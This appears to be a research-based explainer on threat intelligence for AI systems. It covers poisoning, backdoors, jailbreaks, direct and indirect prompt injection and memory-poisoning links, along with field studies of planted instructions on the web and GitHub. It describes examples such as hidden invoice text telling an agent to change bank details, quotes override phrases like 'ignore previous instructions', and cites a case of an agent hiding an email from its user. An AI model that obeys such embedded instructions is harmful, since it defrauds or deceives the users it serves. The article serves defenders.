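# Threat intelligence for AI systems: tracking manipulation, data poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on agents

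## What is threat intelligence, and which attacks on AI systems does it follow?

Threat intelligence is the practice of gathering and analysing evidence about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, so that defenders can recognise and stop attacks that others have already seen. Companies and governments have long used it against malware and network intruders. AI systems now read email, search company files and operate software for their users, and security teams have begun to use threat intelligence against attacks on the model, the data behind it, the text and images it reads, and the programs it can operate.

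*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes threat information from threat intelligence. Threat information is anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker. It becomes intelligence once someone has combined it, interpreted it and added enough context for a decision. For example, a list of ten thousand suspicious internet addresses is information. An analyst can turn it into intelligence that a hospital can use by adding that forty of the addresses belong to a group now attacking hospitals and that most of the others are probably out of date.

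### What a threat intelligence team does

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment and it installs malware. The company's security team collects the file, the email that carried it, and the record of internet addresses that the infected machine contacted afterwards. It then works out what the program does, whether anyone has seen it before, and whether it fits the habits of a known group. The team passes its findings to the company's administrators, who set their scanners to look for the same file on other machines. It often shares them with other firms in the industry too, which block the address or search their own computers. The aim, in a phrase that Johnson and colleagues borrow from the security specialist Tony Sager, is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

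A firm that receives a threat warning must confirm that it is correct and relevant, and weigh the harm of acting on it against the harm of ignoring it, since a mistaken blocklist entry can cut off a legitimate customer. Sharing a warning also carries a risk for the sender, because attackers who learn what defenders have noticed may change their methods.

Much of what teams exchange consists of indicators and techniques. An indicator is an observable trace that suggests an attack. The standard example from malware work is a file hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a scanner can spot known malware without running it.

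A technique is a named method an attacker uses to reach a goal. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on computer networks that gives each technique a number. For example, T1003, OS Credential Dumping, is the copying of passwords and other login secrets from an operating system. Many malicious programs do this, so a defender who watches for the behaviour may catch a program whose hash nobody has recorded. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI.

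### The parts of an AI system that an attacker can reach

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. For example, a company's accounts department might use an agent to read the invoices that suppliers email, search the company's files on those suppliers, send email and queue payments. These are ordinary abilities for an agent. This accounts agent uses a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The company licenses the model from an outside developer.

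The developer trained the model mostly on text it gathered from the public web, too much for anyone to read through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, to make the most efficient use of computing power. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and most people call their trained values the model's weights. An attacker can change the model's behaviour by altering its weights, or obtain the model by copying them.

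Once the agent is running, nearly everything it works on reaches the model as one stream of text. The stream opens with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the people who built the application. A request from a clerk, the body of an email and the wording of an invoice may follow. The agent also retrieves documents, using a search program that picks out passages from the supplier files and pastes them into the stream. It may have a stored memory, a set of notes from earlier tasks ("this supplier bills quarterly") that the model reads during later ones.

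An agent's model only writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that makes another program send an email or queue a payment. Those programs need credentials, the passwords and keys that open the mailbox and the payment system, and these credentials are a large part of what makes the agent worth attacking.

Outsiders can reach some of these parts much more easily than others. Changing the weights requires access to the developer or to the supply chain that delivers the model, but anyone can email the accounts agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why attacks through such text are hard to prevent. A database processes commands and data separately, so a programmer can keep them apart permanently. A language model processes all its text the same way, by predicting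 the next token, so it has no built-in boundary between an instruction to obey and a document to summarise. Developers can mark the outside text or train the model to prioritise some instructions over others. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved.

He therefore recommends limiting what a model can do, and passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. The accounts agent breaks this rule by design, because it reads mail from strangers and can queue payments. Removing either ability would make it a good deal safer but rather less useful.

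### Attacks before a model goes into service

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data, or with documents it later retrieves, to change its behaviour. Attackers can poison training data when the developer gathers it from the web, or later, when the developer refines the model on worked examples and human ratings. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require a break-in. Dataset publishers sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put new material at the old addresses.

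Retrieval poisoning happens after deployment. A false bank account number in a supplier file would poison the data the accounts agent retrieves without changing its model. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning of such a document store under indirect prompt injection (discussed below), so two teams could log the same incident under different names.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker plants it before deployment, by poisoning the training data or altering the weights, and later exploits it by getting the trigger into the model's input. The trigger might be a small square of white pixels for an image classifier, or a phrase that switches off a language model's refusals. Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything or wrong about one chosen subject, but backdoors are especially hard to detect because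 tests without the trigger show nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived a customer's further training, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

Supply-chain compromise is an attack on an AI system through a component its builders took from outside, such as a ready-made model, a dataset, a software package or an add-on. Attackers tamper with the component before it reaches the system, usually before deployment, although an update can bring it into a system that is already running. The component may hide a backdoor or contain conventional malicious code, which can be identified by conventional indicators such as file hashes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists hashes of malicious model files that investigators found on Hugging Face, a site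 where developers share models.

### Attacks on a running system

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. The attack happens during deployment and leaves the model itself unchanged. The best-known cases come from computer vision, where researchers have made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Attackers who have the model's weights can calculate which small changes will mislead it most. Attackers without the weights can send the model many queries and learn from its answers, or build the input against a different model and hope it also fools the target. For example, an attacker could change a few pixels in a scanned invoice so that an AI accounts agent reads it as a bill for ten times the amount.

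A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. It also happens at run time, and it requires no more access than any customer has. Many jailbreaks create a conflict between behaviors the model was trained to have. For example, if a user asks it to play a character who never says no, following the instruction conflicts with being cautious. Other jailbreaks put the request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

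Sources define "jailbreak" differently. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), a taxonomy from the financial industry's information-sharing body, uses the term for a lasting state in which the model keeps ignoring its safeguards without further trickery. A count based on that definition would be lower than one that includes every successful prompt.

Direct prompt injection is input from a system's own user that overrides the instructions of the people who built the application. It works because, at run time, the application joins the user's words to the system prompt and the model processes both together. For example, a clerk might tell the accounts agent that its approval limits no longer apply. Vassilev and colleagues treat jailbreaks and direct injections as overlapping kinds of attack by the user. A jailbreak is defined by its goal of getting round a restriction, while an injection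 is defined by its mechanism and may have a different goal, such as making the model reveal its system prompt, which a company may regard as a trade secret. Researchers using a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. It also happens at run time, but the attacker is a third party, who may have no account on the system, and the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. An attacker could do the same to the accounts agent with an invoice that says, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the file and pay today. A person who opens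 the invoice would not see that text.

Researchers have demonstrated that the planted text can send the model to a second page that holds the real instructions, or instruct an email assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. It can also instruct the assistant to email copies of the text to everyone in the user's address book, which would make the prompt a worm. FS-ISAC also lists stored prompt injection, in which the instructions sit in a database that the model consults. Instructions could also be saved in an agent's memory, where they might redirect a payment days later, after somebody has deleted the original email.

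Some attacks extract information from an AI system without changing its behaviour. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its structure or weights. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues group these as attacks on privacy. They can also help an attacker prepare other attacks, since an attacker with a good copy of a model can test adversarial inputs on it in private.

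Different organisations hold the evidence for all these attacks, because one may gather the data, another train the model and a third build the application. The company that runs the accounts agent can keep telemetry, meaning records of incoming emails, the model's output and the tool calls that followed, but it can't see the training data, which the developer can. The developer may never see the invoices that the agent receives.

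### AI as target and AI as weapon

Criminals and spies also use AI to attack ordinary computers and the people who own them. FS-ISAC puts these attacks in their own category, which includes phishing messages, deepfakes and malware made with a generative model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK techniques, and found that 560 of the accounts had used Anthropic's models to develop malware.

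Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write a password stealer has attacked an AI system and then used it to attack others. The jailbreak leaves text in the chatbot's logs, and the password stealer leaves a file on a victim's computer. The people defending the chatbot and those defending the computer may never learn that they are looking at the same attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to the older classifications of computer crime. That is sensible for a catalogue of methods specific to machine learning, but a security team has to track those attacks too. A thief who steals the password to the accounts agent's mailbox can read every invoice and write to suppliers in the agent's name without using any method specific to AI.

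## How does tracking attacks on AI differ from tracking malware?

Suppose an accounts agent receives two fraudulent invoices. One is a PDF that contains malicious code. The other contains no code, only instructions, hidden in white type, to change the supplier's bank details and pay today. Malware analysts have decades of practice with files like the first, but much of that practice is of little use on the second.

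### What an analyst can extract from each invoice

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how security teams produce threat intelligence, describes an attack that begins with an infected PDF. A script in the PDF downloads malware from a remote server. The malware contacts a command-and-control server, which the attackers use to direct it, and scans the company's network. It finds a database service with Log4Shell, a widely known software flaw, uses the flaw to break in and copies out gigabytes of data.

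The company's defences record different parts of the attack. A sandbox, which opens suspicious files in isolation and observes what they do, identifies the PDF as malicious. An intrusion detection system flags the traffic to the command-and-control server, and monitoring software on the company's machines logs the scanning. An analyst can extract the hash of the PDF, the addresses of the attackers' servers, the flaw they used and the order of events from these records, and can match the events to techniques in ATT&CK. She then removes the company's machine names and internal addresses, and converts the rest into a format that other companies' software can read.

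If she puts the invoice with hidden text into the same sandbox, it opens and nothing else happens. The PDF's hash helps only if the attacker sends the identical file again, and invoices normally differ in number, date and amount. She can still record the sender's address, the wording of the hidden paragraph, the white type and the new bank account number. The account number may be the most useful, because the fraud needs a working account to receive the money, and opening another is probably harder than rewriting a paragraph.

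An analyst needs the agent's telemetry to tell whether it followed injected instructions. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and its use of tools. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

Such logs are hard to share. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, and 17 named the exposure of sensitive information as a difficulty in sharing intelligence. In an injection, the attacker's text is mixed in with the company's supplier records and the clerk's instructions, so the analyst has to separate them before sharing anything.

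| | Malicious code | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | A program, or a file that starts one | Ordinary text that a model reads |
| Does it work every time? | Usually, on a machine with the right flaw | Only with some probability |
| What ends the life of an exact match? | A change to the file | A change of wording |
| What does a fix achieve? | An update can close the flaw | Training and filters lower the odds |
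| What proves success? | The program running, or traffic to the attacker's server | An action that the user did not want |
| What points to the attacker? | Reused tools, servers and habits | Mostly the sender, web addresses and bank accounts |

### Attacks that work only some of the time

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) compares prompt injection with older attacks that slip commands into a database or an operating system. The older attacks are deterministic, meaning the same input to the same system gives the same result. With prompt injection, the same input can give different results, partly because language models usually pick each token with some randomness.

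In July 2026 Anthropic published results from testing its model Claude Opus 5 against 1,130 injection attacks that people had devised against various models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was lower, so successes seem to cluster in certain scenarios, while nearly all attacks fail in others.

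An attack's chance of success also depends on what the model is doing. Without added safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in coding tests and 29.7% in browser tests, though the attackers and the number of tries also differed between the two.

Analysts warning about an infected PDF can name the software version on which its code runs. To warn about hidden text, they would have to name the model, its version and the application around it, and give a success rate. Five failed attempts don't show that the text is harmless, because an attack that works 3.1% of the time has about an 85% chance of failing five times in a row. A low success rate may still be enough for the attacker. At 0.2%, hidden text sent to ten thousand AI agents that handle accounts would succeed about twenty times.

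### How to tell that an attack succeeded

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most real attackers would succeed less often, because the organisers let participants see the preceding conversation and told them exactly which action to trigger.

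In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final reply. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, one of which is a fake advertisement containing the attacker's text. The assistant then marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, which looks ordinary to the user.

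The organisers therefore relied mainly on programs that compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action, and scored the final reply separately for concealment. That works well in a competition, where the organisers know in advance which action is harmful, but a company's security team doesn't know this. Updating a supplier's bank details is part of the accounts agent's job, and the tool call looks the same whether or not the supplier has changed banks. The team has to check the call against what the clerk asked for and what the supplier confirms by telephone. With malware, finding the program running on a machine is usually enough to prove a break-in.

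### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1, with long appendices of indicators. The security specialist David Bianco noticed that defenders were using the list of internet domains but mostly neglecting the data on how the group's tools behaved. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) he ranked indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders detect and block them.

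Hashes are at the bottom. They are extremely accurate, since two different files almost never share one, but changing a single bit of a file gives it a new hash. Internet addresses come next, and any reasonably capable attacker can switch them easily. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because the attacker has to register, pay for and host them, and a new one may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

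The level above these covers the distinctive traces that an attacker's software leaves on networks and machines. Bianco's example is a scanning tool that identifies itself to websites with a misplaced space or semicolon. If defenders block requests with that mistake, the attacker has to work out what gave the tool away and fix it. The next level is the tool itself. A group that loses a tool has to find or write another and learn to use it. The top level is the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures, such as copying login secrets from one machine and reusing them on another. Attackers who can no longer use these have to learn new ways of working, and Bianco thinks many would give up.

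His ranking assumes that defenders respond quickly enough to make a difference. It is still in use, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes how MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense based a method for building detections on it.

Exact text matching belongs at the bottom of the pyramid, and text is even easier to change than a program. Someone who edits malware has to make sure it still runs, but someone who edits the hidden paragraph can replace "pay today" with "settle this before close of business", and a model will probably read the two in much the same way. David C warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" for this reason. Attackers can also encode the words or draw them with punctuation marks, as Brodt and colleagues describe.

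The three-week competition gives some idea of how much attacks vary. It produced 8,648 successful attacks after Dziemian and colleagues used hashes to remove exact duplicates within each pairing of model and scenario. A blocklist of all 8,648 would stop only an attacker who reused one verbatim.

Defenders can do better by looking for how an attacker hides the text. An honest supplier has little reason to put white type or invisible characters in an invoice, whatever the wording. This method falls roughly in the middle of the pyramid, because the attacker has to find another way to hide the text but can keep the rest of the attack.

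There is evidence that general attack strategies outlast particular wordings. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models. To share such findings, teams need names for the strategies. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, points out that people use "prompt injection" for an attack's delivery, intent, impact and technique all at once. Recording an incident only as "prompt injection" is therefore about as informative as recording it only as "malware".

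The top of the pyramid may not be as painful for these attackers, because Bianco's argument relies on the time people need to learn new behaviour. Anthropic tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan program that searches for working injections and improves with practice. An attacker with a similar program might find a new approach without learning much. Rules about the agent's actions may be harder to evade than rules about text. For example, the company could hold every payment to an account number that changed in the past month. An attacker could get round that by waiting, but not by rewording the invoice.

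### Why an update doesn't close the hole

When a software maker fixes a flaw like Log4Shell, every customer who installs the update is safe from attacks that depend on that flaw. A whole class of attack can also fade. David C recalls that SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Programmers widely adopted the methods that prevent it only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

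Prompt injection has no such remedy, but developers have made it much less likely to work. In coding tests without added safeguards or extended reasoning, Anthropic found that Shade succeeded in 17.44% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against its successor, Opus 5. Even against Opus 5, at least one of 200 attempts worked in 8 of the 40 scenarios. Bruce Schneier, one of Brodt's co-authors, concludes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter replied that nobody has proved it impossible, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That seems logically right, but it doesn't help a company that has to use today's models.

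The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its claim on a test in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. But Anthropic ran the test with its strongest safeguards on, and with the same safeguards the older Opus 4.8 had already failed in only one scenario. If one scenario in a hundred were vulnerable, a test of this size would still find no successful attacks more than a quarter of the time.

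Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still be open to new ones. A shared threat intelligence list of attacks is one such set. A model update can also make an entry on the list obsolete. Brodt and colleagues note that individual jailbreaks lose their effect as developers change their models and filters, while the underlying weakness remains. Whoever maintains the list therefore has to keep retesting its entries.

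### Who is behind the attack

Analysts attribute malware partly by finding the same tools and servers in several attacks. Bianco mentions that Mandiant's appendices covered more than 40 tools used by APT1, a group that Mandiant linked to a unit of the Chinese army. A group that has invested in its own tools tends to keep using them, and each use gives analysts more evidence.

Analysts can learn much less about an author from a paragraph of hidden text than from malware, because the text is short and anyone who sees it can copy it. Dziemian and colleagues have published 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model for other researchers to use, and a criminal could paste one into an invoice. Outsiders copy malware too, but a complicated program usually contains more details specific to its makers.

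The better clues are often conventional. Text that makes an agent send data out or fetch further instructions from a web page has to include an address, and a fraudulent invoice has to include a bank account. An analyst can link these addresses and accounts to other crimes just as she would if the attacker had targeted a human clerk.

### Fingerprints for models and datasets

When attackers tamper with a model or its training data, there may be no suspicious message to examine. Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange propose that defenders treat suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and modified training scripts as indicators, alongside the usual file hashes and internet addresses. One such indicator would be a line in a training script that relabels certain images.

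Exact hashes work poorly for AI models because developers often modify them. Any further training changes the weights, so a retrained copy of a known malicious model has a new hash. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore turn to similarity hashing, which gives similar items similar codes. In one form, deep hashing, a program extracts features, such as patterns in a model's weights or architecture or a numerical summary of a dataset, and converts them into a short string of ones and zeros.

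To compare two items, the program counts the places where their codes differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, the codes 10110100 and 10100110 differ in the fourth and seventh places, so their Hamming distance is 2. Two random 8-digit codes would differ in four places on average. A defender chooses a maximum distance and flags any model whose code is within that distance of a known malicious model's code. A higher maximum catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless models.

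Krawczyk and colleagues also suggest borrowing methods from malware analysis. Fuzzy hashing scores partial matches between files, while TLSH and LZJD condense each file into a short digest that a program can compare quickly. Bianco places fuzzy hashes at the "tools" level of his pyramid, well above ordinary hashes, because they can still match a file after small changes.

Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not test any of these indicators on attacks. They expect similarity searches to find previously unseen malicious models if they resemble known ones. But an attacker can make a backdoored model by slightly altering a legitimate one, so its code may be as close to the clean original's as to those of other backdoored copies. A match would then show where the model came from, but not whether it is safe.

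### What existing methods already cover

Many attacks on AI systems don't require new indicators, because they use methods that security teams already look for. A criminal can steal passwords, find a model server that its owner has left open to the internet, or publish an infected software package and wait for a company to install it.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, examined 854 collections of machine-learning code. The most frequent weaknesses were denial of service (which lets an attacker crash or overload a program), poor checking of inputs, and buffer overflow (writing past the memory set aside for a program). All three are much older than today's AI systems, and the defences the researchers list include ordinary software updates. The researchers counted flaws in code, so their figures don't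 show how often attackers used them. Still, neglecting updates to focus on prompt injection is probably a mistake.

Older methods also work quite well for malicious model files. Krawczyk and colleagues compiled a list of account names, internet addresses and hashes that any malware team could use without knowing how a neural network works.

Security researchers disagree about how closely malicious prompts resemble malware. Brodt and colleagues call these prompts "promptware" and describe a seven-stage kill chain (the sequence of steps in an attack) that starts with the injection, continues with spying and spreading, and ends with theft or damage. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents. In their abstract they report at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they report at least 15. According to a summary by the security company Anvilogic, the researcher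 Thomas Roccia finds the label unhelpful because prompts aren't software in the usual sense and the word often just means prompt injection. He would rather add attacks on language models to the catalogues of attacker behaviour that security teams already use.

The dispute is mostly about what to call these attacks. If Brodt and colleagues are right about the stages, older methods should still catch many of the attacks at the later ones. For example, if hidden text makes the accounts agent email supplier records to an unknown address, the company's mail monitoring can flag that address even if nobody finds the text.

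## What instructions aimed at AI systems have been found in the wild?

The number of planted instructions may be far larger than the number that agents read, and larger still than the number that cause a loss. If a fraudster emails invoices with hidden instructions to a thousand companies, many of the companies will have no AI agent to read them, and some agents that do read them will ignore the hidden text. Most field studies do little more than search public pages and count the planted instructions they find. To learn whether an agent read an instruction and did harm, researchers would need the agent's telemetry and usually the victim's records too.

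### Separating attacks from articles about attacks

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which reports a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. The researchers then had Google's model Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the document around it, and checked the results by hand.

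Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the same archive's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They made many of these phrases by swapping words in known injections, such as "commands" for "instructions". They found 27,860 matches, grouped those with the same wording and surroundings, and inspected pages from the doubtful groups. This left 12,075 injections on 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website). More than half of the matches were false alarms, and 71% of the hosts with matches had only false alarms.

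Phrase searches work even worse on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, because programmers often talk about prompt injection. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), who work for the security company Radware, searched a month of GitHub discussions for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text written by AI review tools and by the projects' owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false. Some were bug reports that quoted an injection, and 53 were ordinary English such as "return exactly".

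The researchers searched instead for hidden text, whatever its wording. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. Of 142.7 million items on GitHub, 4.9 million contained hidden text other than routine software markers. One language model screened these items and a stronger one re-examined those it flagged, which left 13,141. A further check found that in 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into each new contribution. Without that check, the researchers would have attributed this text to contributors.

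Nakibly and Babo reviewed the remaining 5,251 items individually and accepted 2,281 as text aimed at AI. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the items as attacks, but only 32 of those were. It had also missed 11 attacks, which it had labelled as attempts to influence an agent's writing style. Publishing the model's labels unchecked would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

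Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports the same difficulty at the security company Forcepoint, and recommends checking whether a passage is hidden and whether it gives an instruction or quotes one. But a search for hidden text misses instructions in plain view, and a search for English phrases misses other languages, disguised wording and text inside images. Common Crawl also omits most social media and pages behind a login. If a website shows an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents, Common Crawl's copy of the page will look clean.

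### Who plants instructions on web pages?

The 12,075 injections in Common Crawl amount to about 10 per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo give a rate of 13 per million because they divide a total of 15,387 injections by the same number of addresses. That total includes 3,312 that Khodayari and colleagues found through Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet. The extra cases help to describe injections, but they shouldn't count towards a rate for Common Crawl.

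Website operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and forum posts. So it seems uncommon for strangers to leave instructions on honest websites, at least on the part of the web that Common Crawl covers.

Khodayari and colleagues worked out the purpose of all 15,387 injections from their wording. Some had more than one purpose, so the figures below overlap.

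| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the model's output | 8,469 | 1,840 | Return a long list of random numbers |
| Restrict use of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore previous instructions and do something unrelated |
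| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 24 | Delete a database |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Most of the injected instructions are part of a dispute between website owners and the programs that collect their pages. Harmful commands and attempts at theft make up about 1% of the total. The number of injections is a poor guide to how many people are involved, because 54 templates account for 95% of them. One template, which asks for a story on some subject, appears 1,463 times on only two hosts.

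Google found a similar mixture. Some site owners planted pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them, in at least one case with text that a marketing program had apparently generated. One owner tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also saw a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the user's files.

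Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. If the numbers are small, a single website that repeats an injection on many pages could account for the whole increase.

Injections can be far more common where the writer has something to gain and can guess that a model will read the text. Nakibly and Babo cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found hidden injections in about 1% of résumés. That is roughly a thousand times the rate for web addresses. The average rate for the whole web may therefore be a poor guide to how often an AI agent that handles accounts will find injections in its mailbox.

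About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to human readers by their criteria. Roughly half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in comments or in data meant for search engines. When the text was part of the displayed page, its writers often hid it with faint colours, tiny type or another element placed on top. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, so some of it was probably legible.

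To find out how long injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% had already contained an injection three months earlier, and 66% a year earlier. A snapshot is more likely to include an injection that stays up for years than one that lasts a week, so the typical lifetime is shorter than these figures suggest. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared, often because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed.

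### What people hide on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue (a bug report or request) and pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that GitHub users created from June to September 2026. They added older items and comments from GH Archive, a partial record of GitHub activity. The 2,281 findings amount to 16 per million items. This is close to the rate found on the web, but the two studies looked for different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

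In 1,519 of the findings, a project was instructing its own agents. For example, several agents may choose tasks from the same list of issues. To claim a task, an agent posts a hidden message, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion, and the earliest claim wins. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of messages of this kind. Between June and September, the rate of such messages rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, which accounts for most of the overall growth in hidden text aimed at AI.

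Another 374 findings were attempts to influence what an AI system wrote, including 43 requests for an AI code reviewer to write in Japanese. A further 345 were restrictions on visiting agents, such as an instruction to leave a section of a form for a human to complete.

These harmless uses could make attacks easier. Anyone who can comment on a project can type the same hidden messages that its agents use. Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages in 10 projects that recorded an approval, declared a change ready to merge or noted that a check had been bypassed. Copying these messages wouldn't work if the software that reads them checks who wrote them, which Nakibly and Babo didn't examine. They found no attacker who had copied a project's real format.

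The researchers found only 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, about one in 3.3 million items. Eleven of these were copies of the same issue, which one account had filed in separate repositories of its own (a repository holds a project's files). The hidden text instructed any agent fixing the bug to first follow the account and mark all its projects as favourites.

Nineteen of the 43 attacks aimed to steal passwords or keys from the agent, 16 to get it to do something else for the attacker, and 8 to forge a decision. In July 2026, for example, someone filed a plausible bug report for Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent. In a hidden comment, the attacker instructed the agent that looks for duplicate reports to encode an access token and save it under a name that resembled the agent's normal output. Another attacker used a game's feature-request system to ask for a new command that would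 secretly award him a million points.

Nakibly and Babo found four more attacks in the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories. A README is the introductory page that a project's maintainers write for visitors. In one attack, the project's own lead developer had added an encoded instruction to buy a cryptocurrency token. The researchers found no attacks in the READMEs of 250,000 newly created repositories.

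On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 hidden-text attacks were still online and unchanged. Seven others had disappeared because the account that planted them deleted its own repositories. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Closing an issue marks it as finished but does not remove the text, so an agent can still read it.

### Links that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory

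A company can also hide an instruction in a link. Many AI assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a request already filled in, and websites use these links for buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft (2026) found buttons whose request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations. The user receives the summary and may never see the instruction.

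This method differs from hidden text on a web page because the request arrives in the user's own input box. An assistant that gives user input more authority than outside documents has little basis for rejecting it. Microsoft lists the method under MITRE ATLAS's entry for memory poisoning.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including a security company, and none appeared to be a criminal operation. The companies needed little skill, since anyone can download software that produces these buttons. Its makers promote it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

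Microsoft counted the prompts but not the memories they altered. It says that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred. It illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding these links.

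Microsoft suggests searching for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This search should catch the prompts Microsoft published, but it would also flag a legitimate summary button whose prompt includes an instruction to cite sources. Microsoft gives no false-positive rate for the search.

### Payment fraud and criminal tools

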